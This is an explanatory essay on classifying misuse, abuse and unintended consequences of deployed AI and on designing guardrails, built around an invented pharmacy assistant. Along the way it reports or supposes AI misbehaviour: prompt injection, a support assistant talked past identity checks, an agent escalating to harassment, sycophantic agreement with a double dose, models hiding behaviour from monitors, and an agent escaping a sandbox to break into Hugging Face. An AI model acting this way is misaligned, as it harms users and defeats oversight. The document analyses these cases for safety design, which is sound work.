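# Misuse and unintended consequences of deployed AI, and how to design guardrails against each

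## What misuse, abuse and unintended consequences are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause harm in two broad ways. Some people use them to harm others deliberately. For example, criminals clone the voice of a relative or a company director to persuade a victim to transfer money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases as well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. Other harm is unintended, as when a patient asks a chatbot a sensible question about her tablets and follows a wrong answer. A guardrail is any technical or organisational measure that makes either kind of harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter on certain questions or a pharmacist who reads an answer before it goes out.

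The provider builds a system for a stated use, its intended purpose. The deployer puts the system to work in an organisation or a product, and the user operates it. The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the European Union's AI Act, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applies them to 9,001 recorded AI incidents. The roles can be awkward to assign. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited one of its AI systems as deployers of that system.

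### One word, several meanings

"Misuse" is the term that causes the most confusion. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories, none of which requires malicious intent. Use is choosing to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator stops monitoring properly or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly after repeated false alarms. Abuse sounds the oddest today, because it refers to designers and managers automating a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who remain in it.

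Much writing on AI policy uses "misuse" for the opposite case. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Other works mix the two senses. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies "misuse" both to hostile attacks and to a language model that gives wrong medical advice to a trusting user. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, lists users who unknowingly misuse a system under unintentional harms. Two colleagues can therefore agree that they have "dealt with misuse" when they are thinking of different work.

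Researchers also classify overreliance, which means trusting a system further than its reliability warrants, in different ways. Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as overreliance. Bengio and colleagues place automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output without enough scrutiny, among the effects of AI on society at large. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, put overreliance under human-computer interaction, separate from "malicious actors and misuse". They gathered 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and found that the classifications used even shared terms inconsistently. By their coding, 34% of the risks were intentional and 35% unintentional, and for the remaining 31% the source left unclear whether anyone intended the harm. These percentages reflect what the documents discuss and don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

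### Four groups and three categories

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts paths to harm into four groups, each containing those that similar countermeasures would block. The groups differ mainly in which actor, if any, has bad intent. The paper was written for the AI company Google DeepMind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across most non-physical tasks, but it applies the four groups to harms from AI in general.

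Misuse occurs when a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment occurs when the AI system "knowingly" causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that causes harm without the system "knowing" that it would. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

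Here, a system causes harm "knowingly" when the cause lies inside the model or its training, where an investigator could in principle find it. Such harm counts as misalignment. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that judges an argument more kindly once the user has said that he likes it, perhaps because the people who rated its answers in training rewarded agreement. Harm counts as a mistake when it results from circumstances the system had no information about, as when it tells a joke about death to someone who happens to be at a funeral. An investigator can sometimes establish misalignment by examining the model alone, but identifying the other groups requires looking at the setting in which people use it.

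Each group of risks calls for different remedies. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands by monitoring use, restricting access and protecting the model from theft. Against misalignment, they propose better oversight during training, backed by controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider. Ordinary safety engineering can address mistakes through more capable systems, testing, staged release, checks on each action before it takes effect, and no deployment where a single error would be catastrophic. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply alone. Shah and colleagues add that the groups overlap and do not cover everything. They leave mistakes and structural risks out of the rest of their paper because their subject is harm on the scale of humanity. That choice does not suit a shop or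 a hospital, since mistakes are probably most of what the deployer of an ordinary product has to deal with.

Bengio and colleagues, in a report for governments, use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions (unreliable output and the loss of human control over a system) and systemic risks, which arise when a whole society adopts the technology. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The three categories are based more on how harm happens than on how to remedy it, and they too overlap. The report's chapter on malicious use also discusses companion apps that foster psychological dependence in their users, which can happen without a malicious actor. DeepMind's principle of sorting by what would help is a better guide for choosing guardrails.

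### The terms from here on

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines and can place, change or cancel repeat orders. The assistant has 1,000,000 conversations a week, of which 200 are abusive and 100,000 change an order.

From here on, misuse means use outside the intended purpose, whether or not anybody means harm. Abuse is misuse by someone who means to harm others. Many sources call this "malicious use" or simply "misuse". At the invented pharmacy, a man who knows his former partner's personal details poses as her and cancels her epilepsy medicine. Good-faith misuse is misuse by someone who doesn't mean to harm others. For example, a customer with chest pain asks the assistant whether it is his heart, which is a question for a doctor, not a medicines service. An unintended consequence is harm that nobody involved meant to cause,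 from a system used for its intended purpose. For example, a customer with two repeat orders asks the assistant to stop "the old tablets", and it cancels the wrong ones.

The table sorts these cases, and two more from the same invented pharmacy, by the definitions above.

| At the invented pharmacy | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man cancels his former partner's medicine | Misuse | Malicious use | Abuse |
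| A customer asks for a diagnosis and gets a wrong one | Mistake | Malfunction | Good-faith misuse |
| The assistant cancels the wrong order | Mistake | Malfunction | Unintended consequence |
| The assistant agrees that a double dose is fine, because training rewarded agreement | Misalignment | Malfunction | Unintended consequence |
| Staff stop checking the assistant's answers | Mistake or structural risk | Systemic risk | Unintended consequence, through overreliance |

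Good-faith misuse is the border case between abuse and unintended consequences. As with abuse, the system is doing a job nobody designed it for, and a provider who thinks only in terms of permitted and forbidden uses will refuse both. If a refusal stops the former partner, nothing more is needed, but the man with chest pain still needs to be directed to an ambulance. For design purposes, good-faith misuse therefore belongs with the unintended consequences. Whether the provider could have foreseen the misuse is a separate legal question.

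Routine work is also much more common than abuse, so even a low error rate can cause as many incidents. If the invented assistant gets one order change in 500 wrong, it produces 200 wrong orders a week, the same as the number of abusive conversations. These counts alone can't determine which problem deserves more money, because one malicious cancellation may do more damage than a hundred wrong deliveries of hay-fever tablets.

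### What an adversary changes

Unlike an ordinary fault, an adversary changes tactics in response to a guardrail, so the protection a guardrail gives has to be calculated differently for each.

Suppose a check on the invented assistant stops 99 in every 100 attempts to get into another person's orders. If the attempts were honest slips, that figure would settle the matter: one in a hundred gets through, this week and next, until the model or the customers change. An abuser who meets a refusal tries again. With an independent 1% chance each time, the probability of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and an abuser who learns something from each refusal does better than that. Now let the pharmacy lock the account after ten failures. The probability falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, a little under 10%, although the check itself is no better than before. (An abuser with several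 accounts gets some of it back.)

This difference also affects testing. A fair sample of ordinary conversations gives a usable estimate of how often honest requests go wrong, but not of abuse, because abusers have not yet seen the guardrail. Shah and colleagues therefore give the red team, the people who look for ways to make a system do harm, advantages that an outsider would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences, to compensate for the greater effort a real attacker might put in.

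Accidental harm also tends to be easier to discover than abuse. A customer who receives the wrong tablets has good reason to ring the pharmacy, and the complaint identifies the fault, whereas abusers hide what they are doing. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, each of which may look innocent. Some harm still goes unreported, because customers may never notice a wrong answer and people who fall for AI-driven fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment.

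The distinction affects how researchers investigate AI agents, which act through tools instead of only producing text. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) first separates cases by whether the agent's operator was benign or malicious. It then classifies the benign operator's failures by their source and the malicious operator's attacks by their target. In one of its examples, an agent told to reduce the number of departing customers finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. An engineer has to know where that behaviour came from to repair it, whereas knowing what an attacker is after is more useful for defending against an attack.

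Two kinds of case blur the line. In the first, the user is honest and the adversary is somewhere else. Someone plants an instruction in a web page that the invented assistant reads, and the assistant changes a customer's order to suit the attacker. This is prompt injection, and a definition of misuse that looks only at the user's intentions does not fit it well. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a work on agents that operate computers, guards against the confusion: a behaviour counts as "unintended" there only if both the user's instruction and everything the agent meets along the way are free of manipulation. (Its sense of the word is otherwise narrower than the one used here, since it leaves out plain lack of skill.)

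The second kind is the misaligned model. Shah and colleagues describe the AI itself as the adversary here. They warn that a developer who feeds a monitor's findings back into training may end up with a model that hides the bad behaviour instead of losing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Some faults therefore change in response to the guardrail, even though no person intended harm.

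### Where a guardrail can sit

There are six places to put one, and most can serve against both kinds of harm, though seldom with the same measure.

- Training: the provider teaches the model to decline harmful requests, or to admit that it does not know. Removing a dangerous capability altogether would be cleaner, but Shah and colleagues report that the technique remains elusive and may cost too much useful ability.
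- Filters: a classifier, which is a model that labels a request, an answer or an action as allowed or not, checks what goes in and what comes out.
- Product design: the deployer decides what the system can do at all, and what a person must confirm first. An AI system for cooling a data centre, which Shah and colleagues cite, had its actions checked so that the building stayed within safe operating limits.
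- Accounts: identity checks, limits on repeated attempts, suspension, and the reservation of risky functions for vetted users.
- Organisation: somebody reads the complaints, and somebody has the authority to switch a function off.
- Law: the threat of prosecution makes abuse less attractive, and legal duties give companies a reason to pay for the other five.

Bengio and colleagues recommend defence in depth, which means layering several safeguards. The number of safeguards available depends on who holds the model. If the provider has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy outside monitored settings and remove its safeguards more easily, and the provider cannot recall it.

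Defences that stop an adversary don't always prevent harm from mistakes. At the invented pharmacy, an identity check stops the man who poses as his former partner, but it doesn't help the customer who has logged in properly and is about to cancel the wrong order. A screen that asks "Cancel these tablets?" helps that customer but doesn't stop the impostor, who clicks yes. Shah and colleagues suggest that where defences must withstand an adversary, they should also be enough to prevent harm from mistakes, and that may hold for the extreme harms they consider.

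### Incentives, structure and negligence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that sorting harms by intent, into misuse and accidents, considers only the last link in the causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is Europe's railways before 1914. On one reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on the First World War, even though the trains worked as their builders intended.

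Their AI example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that a jerky ride would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

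The objection is sound, but the scheme can accommodate it. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author treat structure primarily as a way of looking at any risk and only secondarily as a type of risk, so the Uber crash can be partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives. Incident data give some reason to keep this structural view. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures of the US-registered companies involved. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to things like public information and democratic processes. Part of the gap arises because disclosure rules cover what matters to investors. But a company that bases its own list of risks on what might cost it money will probably leave out much the same harms.

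Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that neither term covers negligence. ("X-risk" is existential risk, such as human extinction.) Calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unforeseeable when people failed to take an obvious risk seriously, while "misuse" suggests that someone intended the harm. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that when deployed products fail, people can call it an accident and still blame the company, as they did with Boeing over the 737 MAX accidents. He thought "structural" sounded more as if nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger granted the point but worried that people would conclude that developers need only be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

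Shah seems to be right about products, since a deployed system has an identifiable provider and deployer. Krueger's point still holds in another form, because whether anyone intended a harm and how much anyone is to blame for it are separate questions, and a two-way split makes it easy to answer both at once. A comment under Whittlestone's post lists the levels that lawyers use, from highest to lowest: intent; oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect; recklessness, where the person knew it might happen; negligence, where the person should have known; and accident, where nobody could have expected them to know. All of these except the first can lie behind an "unintended consequence".

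Suppose the invented pharmacy's head office sets a target for orders completed without staff, and the product team removes the confirmation screen because customers give up there. Wrong cancellations then rise, which is an unintended consequence because nobody aimed for it. If the team's own tests had shown this risk, the team was at least reckless. If it ran no tests, it was probably negligent. Parasuraman and Riley would have called what head office did "abuse".

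## Deciding which kind of failure a harm is

A first complaint rarely shows which kind of failure lies behind it. When a customer of the invented pharmacy rings to ask where her tablets are, a thief may have redirected them, the assistant may have misread her request, or the courier may just be late. Each problem needs a different repair, and some the pharmacy may have to report to a regulator, so someone should find out what happened before anyone changes the system. Five questions help:

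1. What purpose had the provider stated for the system?
2. Did anyone mean harm, and if so, who?
3. Did the system behave as its makers designed it to?
4. Could the provider or deployer have foreseen this use?
5. Who was able to prevent the harm?

Purpose and intent determine whether a harm is classed as misuse or an unintended consequence. Engineers can use the system's behaviour to decide where to look for a fault. The classification does not settle responsibility, which depends partly on foresight and the ability to prevent the harm.

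### Answering the questions

A system's purpose is easiest to establish if the provider wrote it down before release, and it can be hard to recover afterwards. According to a post on the AI Incident Database website, accounts of incidents mostly describe the failure and leave out what the system was for. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore take the purpose from how the provider presents the system. They do not copy it from an incident database, because in cases of misuse the purpose listed there is often the misuser's goal. Recording the misuser's goal as the system's purpose may also explain why "Deepfake Video Generation" is the most common system purpose in an MIT overview of recorded incidents.

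Intent usually concerns the user, but a provider can intend harm too. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "harm by design" as a form of intentional harm, alongside misuse and attacks on AI systems. Someone who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate with an app sold for that purpose is using it as its maker intended. This is neither misuse nor an unintended consequence. The maker can't be expected to build guardrails against it, so stopping it is left to the law.

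Whether a system behaved as designed is a separate question from whether anyone misused it. In April 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant run by Instagram's owner, Meta. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, they used plain text prompts to get the assistant to link existing accounts to new email addresses, which bypassed identity verification. The hackers meant harm, so this was abuse, but the assistant had also failed at a check. A company that recorded only "abuse" might pursue the hackers and leave the fault unfixed.

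Usually several parties could have prevented a harm. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable, interviewed in TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026), holds the developer responsible for the model's basic safety and the deploying business responsible for the permissions and access it gives the system. The parties include managers as well as engineers, since *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) attributes many of the 202 privacy and ethical incidents it analyses to organisational failings.

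### Three incidents at the invented pharmacy

In the first incident, a customer going on holiday asks the assistant to bring her repeat order forward by a week. The assistant delays it by a week instead, and she runs out of blood-pressure tablets.

In the second, a man asks how much of his own painkiller he can give to a 20-kilogram patient, and says the patient is his dog. The assistant works out a dose for a child of that weight, and the dog falls ill.

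In the third case, a thief tells the assistant that he has lost his phone. The assistant changes the delivery address on a woman's account without first sending a verification code to the phone, as it should have, and the thief receives her strong painkillers. An automatic fraud rule then correctly freezes the account, and she cannot order her insulin for four days.

| Question | Wrong date | The dog | Stolen painkillers | Missed insulin |
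|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the stated purpose? | Yes | No, the assistant is for people's medicines | No | Yes |
| Did anyone mean harm? | No | No | Yes, the thief | No |
| Did the system behave as designed? | No, it misread the request | No, it ignored the word "dog" | No, it skipped a check | Yes |
| Could the pharmacy have foreseen it? | Yes | Yes, staff at the counter hear the question often | Yes | Yes |
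| Who could have prevented it? | The provider by testing, the pharmacy with a confirmation screen | The pharmacy, by sending such questions to a vet | The provider and the pharmacy | The pharmacy |
| Label | Unintended consequence | Good-faith misuse | Abuse | Unintended consequence |

The theft gets two labels because it led to two harms, only one of which the thief intended. A team that filed the whole incident under "abuse" would probably make the fraud rule stricter, and more customers would then lose access to urgent medicine. The missed insulin needs a different fix, such as letting a pharmacist release an order by telephone while the account stays frozen.

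### Misuse that a maker should expect

Lawyers have long distinguished between misuse that a maker should expect and misuse that nobody could have predicted. The EU's AI Act defines both "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use. Evidence of that purpose includes the instructions, the technical documentation, and the provider's advertising and sales statements. A provider therefore can't advertise a chatbot as a friend for lonely people and then rely on a line in the instructions that limits it to office work.

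Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The dog owner is a clear example. The definition doesn't require the misuser to be honest, so the thief may qualify too. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will have to assess the risks of both proper use and foreseeable misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues told their coders not to judge foreseeability, because it is a legal question.

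American product liability law deals with the same problem after someone has been hurt. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The maker is responsible for injuries from uses it should have expected, including foreseeable misuse. A chair maker, for example, has to allow for people standing on chairs. In California, misuse defeats a claim entirely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and so counts as the sole cause of the harm. More ordinary misuse may still reduce the damages, as the injured person's share of the fault.

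### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, died by suicide in 2025 at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Raine started using the chatbot for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that ChatGPT was a defective product, that it gave a minor detailed suicide instructions, and that OpenAI failed to warn them of known dangers.

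Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists the family's legal claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. The family also argues that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already had the technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI attributes the harm, at least in part, to the boy's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide or self-harm. They also require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* notes. The other defences include comparative fault and Section 230, the American law that largely shields online services from liability for what other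 people post. That law seems hard to apply to text that ChatGPT itself produced.

OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the boy had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used the chatbot. OpenAI's lawyers also say that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.

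To win on strict liability, the parents must show that ChatGPT counts as a product, that its design or lack of warnings made it defective, and that the defect was a substantial cause of their son's death. For negligence, they must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI can win without proving misuse if the parents fail to prove causation. If it relies on misuse as a complete defence, it must show that the use was unforeseeable.

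That looks like the weakest part of its answer. OpenAI had written a rule against this use, and ChatGPT's referrals to crisis services suggest that the company had prepared for it. The argument about causation is stronger, but an earlier risk doesn't rule out that the chatbot made things worse. The referrals may show that the safeguards worked, or that the system detected danger 100 times and kept talking. OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

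Much of this remains allegation on both sides, and outsiders can't check either version. OpenAI says the parents quoted selectively from the chat logs, and it gave the court fuller logs under seal. Its own account of the boy's history, including the claim that he had asked people for help and been ignored, comes from the same logs.

The five questions rule out abuse as defined here, because nobody alleges that OpenAI wanted the boy to come to harm and he was not trying to harm anyone else. They don't settle whether this was good-faith misuse or an unintended consequence. It was misuse if the terms of use set the chatbot's purpose, but an unintended consequence if a general chatbot's purpose is to talk about whatever the user brings up. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, takes the second view, objecting that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to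 act". Under either label, the design problem is to make the system respond safely to a teenager in distress.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT was defective or whether Adam Raine misused it. In a related case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit on the ground that the mother's estate had brought a parallel one in state court. He did not decide whether the chatbot was to blame.

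Foreseeability takes a different form when a user attacks other people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A company can expect some users to plan violence, but a court may treat that differently from knowing which users will. Knowing that such users exist is enough reason to design guardrails for them.

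### The states' suits

State attorneys general have mostly taken a different approach. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. They allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide.

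A user's breach of the terms is probably a weaker defence in these suits than in the Raines', because the central issue here is what OpenAI told its customers. Texas, which has sued under its own deceptive trade practices law, even makes misuse part of its accusation. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports the attorney general's complaint that people improperly used ChatGPT for help with violent acts.

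OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office had already sued in June under consumer-protection and common law. Oregon followed on 17 November with a $2 billion claim (Konnath, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*, 2026). The claims in the eight suits were still allegations when Taylor, Friedman and Matelis discussed the suits on 4 December in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026).

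### Who pays for misuse

Companies have a financial interest in how people label a harm, and Allmendinger and colleagues provide some evidence of how this works. They took 9,001 incidents from three public databases covering January 2016 to September 2026. For each incident, a language model wrote down the system's intended purpose and then classified the use that led to the harm as "within purpose", "misuse" or "unclear". A biased answer to a proper question therefore counts as within purpose, while a voice generator that works perfectly for a fraudster counts as misuse. The model also recorded whether the misuser was the deployer, a user or a third party.

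The paper does not give totals for these labels, although its dataset includes them. The nearest published figure is for the risk category "malicious actors and misuse", which accounts for 3,828 incidents, or 43%. That category leaves out much good-faith misuse, which the paper puts under overreliance and unsafe use. In MIT's overview, a language model also did the labelling, and it marked about half of all reported incidents as intentional. Neither figure shows how common misuse is in real life, since both depend on which incidents people report, and a celebrity deepfake is more likely to make the news than a wrong delivery date.

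Among the 1,901 incidents matched to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures. For 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In most of the fraud cases, a user or third party had misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the victims bear the loss and that it rarely reaches the company, partly because the law shields platforms.

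This fits the simple idea that companies look hardest for the harms they may have to pay for. But the gap is smaller than it seems, because 67% disclosed means 33% missed, compared with 42% missed for fraud. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate accidents from misuse, because the "system failures" include attacks on AI systems, such as the Instagram takeovers.

Companies missed a larger share of incidents involving overreliance and unsafe use than of those involving fraud. Overreliance and unsafe use belongs to a group of risk types for which they missed between 55% and 64% of incidents. Tesla discloses this risk for its driver-assistance systems, whereas Alphabet, Meta and Snap leave it largely undisclosed for their chatbots. Disclosure seems to depend on whether somebody can make the company pay, which depends only partly on whether there is a malicious user. Companies that only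 deployed a system had disclosed the risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that provided the system. A deployer such as the invented pharmacy should probably check its own list of risks for good-faith misuse first.

The study supports only limited conclusions. The databases rely on press coverage, which favours large companies and the English-speaking world. Misuse makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of those matched to filings, because the company that provided or deployed the system is often unnamed in misuse cases. OpenAI is missing from the matched incidents because it does not file with the Commission, although the researchers link it to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet. The filings also show what companies tell investors, which may differ from what they do about a risk.

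Using language models to code the incidents adds some uncertainty. On 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models agreed less well on who had deployed a system, at 0.66 to 0.84, and the paper has no separate figure for the misuse label.

### When the label moves the blame

Calling a harm "misuse" can shift blame from a product to its user, as the Raine family's lawyer complained, and calling a model "rogue" can shift it from the company to the model. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. The Associated Press wrote in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the system did this "on its own". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta,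 still sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards they needed.

Montel argues that calling an AI "rogue" gives companies a scapegoat. He thinks models have no malice or free will, and that an agent that surprises its makers is almost always doing what they optimised it to do, in a way they didn't anticipate. He wants strict limits on permissions and network access, which is roughly what one would expect a security company to recommend. He goes too far when he dismisses the debate about alignment as science fiction. If training has given a model a tendency to break rules, tighter permissions will contain the damage, but the tendency will still be there when somebody loosens them. But he is right that a fault inside the model does not excuse the people who trained it and chose where to run it.

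Judged by the five questions, the Hugging Face break-in looks like an unintended consequence, because OpenAI was running a test and nobody has suggested that it wanted to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI calls it "misaligned model activity", which may well describe the fault accurately. Bonta has asked the court to consider whether the company should have foreseen the break-in and whether it took proper precautions.

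An incident log can avoid both mistakes if each entry describes what people did as well as what the system did. At the invented pharmacy, "customer misused the assistant" would become "a customer asked about his dog, and we had not told the assistant to send such questions to a vet". "The assistant went rogue and cancelled 40 orders" would become "we let the assistant cancel orders without confirmation, and it misread 40 requests".

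## Listing likely harms before release

Before release, a team has no incidents of its own to study, so it must rely on its imagination and other people's incidents. It needs one list of harms that could occur without an adversary and another of possible abuses. Engineers make the first through hazard analysis, going through what the system does and asking how each part could go wrong. They make the second through threat modelling, starting with a person who has a harmful aim and asking what the system would let that person do.

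Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, keeps the terms separate because "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some risks from AI have none. For example, if the invented pharmacy holds a single meeting about "threats", the security staff will probably list thieves, and nobody will mention the customer with two repeat orders.

### Harms without an adversary

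The usual starting point is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which American military engineers developed in the 1940s. The team works through five steps:

1. List the system's functions, meaning everything it does for a user or to a record.
2. For each function, write down the ways it can fail. It may do nothing, do the wrong thing, do it twice or do it too late.
3. Follow each failure to the person it reaches, and describe what happens to them.
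4. Rate how severe that is.
5. Note any check that already exists, and whether it would catch this particular failure.

A chatbot makes the first step awkward, because it will answer almost anything. The invented pharmacy can start with the few actions its assistant can take, and then group the questions by what a customer might do with the answer. Four rows of its list might look like this:

| Function | How it can fail | Effect on the customer | Severity | Existing check |
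|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a repeat order | Cancels the wrong one of two orders | Runs out of epilepsy medicine | Could be fatal | A screen that asks "Cancel these tablets?" without naming them |
| Place a repeat order | Places it twice after a slow reply | Pays twice and has spare tablets at home | Minor for most medicines | The stock system flags two orders within a week |
| Answer a question about a medicine | Gives advice that suits most adults to a woman who has not said she is pregnant | Takes a medicine that may harm the baby | Severe | Small print advising her to ask a pharmacist |
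| Pass an urgent message to a pharmacist | Sends it at 11 p.m. to a queue that staff read at 8 a.m. | Waits nine hours with a severe allergic reaction | Could be fatal | None at night |

A hurried team is most likely to deceive itself when filling in the last column. The pharmacy has a confirmation screen for cancellations, but a customer who wants to cancel "these tablets" will click yes even if the assistant has picked the wrong ones.

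The assistant is working as intended when it answers the pregnant woman's question. Carmakers met the same problem with driver assistance, where a working camera can still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of a design rather than from a fault. It also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, but leaves cyberattacks to other standards. Engineers who follow it look for the conditions in which a working system becomes dangerous. At the invented pharmacy, those might include a pregnancy the customer didn't mention, a medicine she bought elsewhere, or a message in her second language.

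FMEA takes one failure at a time, so it can miss harm that arises between two systems. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks at control instead. Chin lists it among the techniques for risks that do not run in a straight line from cause to harm. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and then draws who controls what. At the invented pharmacy, the customer instructs the assistant, the assistant instructs the ordering system, and a pharmacist can overrule both. For every instruction, the team then asks four questions, here applied to "cancel":

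- When is it dangerous to give the instruction? When the customer still needs the medicine.
- When is it dangerous not to give it? When her doctor has replaced the medicine, since she may take the old and the new together.
- Could it come too early or too late? Yes, if the parcel has already left.
- Could it last too long or stop too soon? Yes, if she asks for a pause during a hospital stay and the order never restarts.

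Last, the team works out how each of these could happen. For example, the assistant might fail to cancel the replaced medicine because the doctor's change has not reached the pharmacy's records. An FMEA of the assistant alone would probably miss this, because the assistant is working correctly.

Many teams score their rows. Traditional FMEA rates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three numbers, which can give a serious harm the same score as a minor one. For example, the pharmacy might rate a wrongly cancelled epilepsy medicine 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection, and a late parcel of hay-fever tablets 2, 9 and 5. Both would score 90. It is safer to sort the rows by severity and use likelihood only to order those of similar severity.

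A team can at least estimate how likely harm is from honest use. Suppose the invented assistant handles 100,000 order changes a week, and 5,000 of them are cancellations by customers with more than one repeat order. If, in trials, it picks the wrong order in one of every 1,000 of these cancellations, the team can expect five wrong cancellations a week, or 260 a year. If one in 20 of those involves a medicine that is dangerous to stop suddenly, the pharmacy should expect about 13 dangerous cases a year before any check catches them.

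### Abuse

A threat model starts with people. For each kind of adversary, the team writes down what they want, how much skill and patience they have, and which feature they would use. Four rows for the invented pharmacy:

| Who | Aim | Skill and patience | Feature | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A former partner | To frighten or control her | No technical skill, but knows her date of birth and will keep at it for months | Order history and cancellation | Security questions that he can answer |
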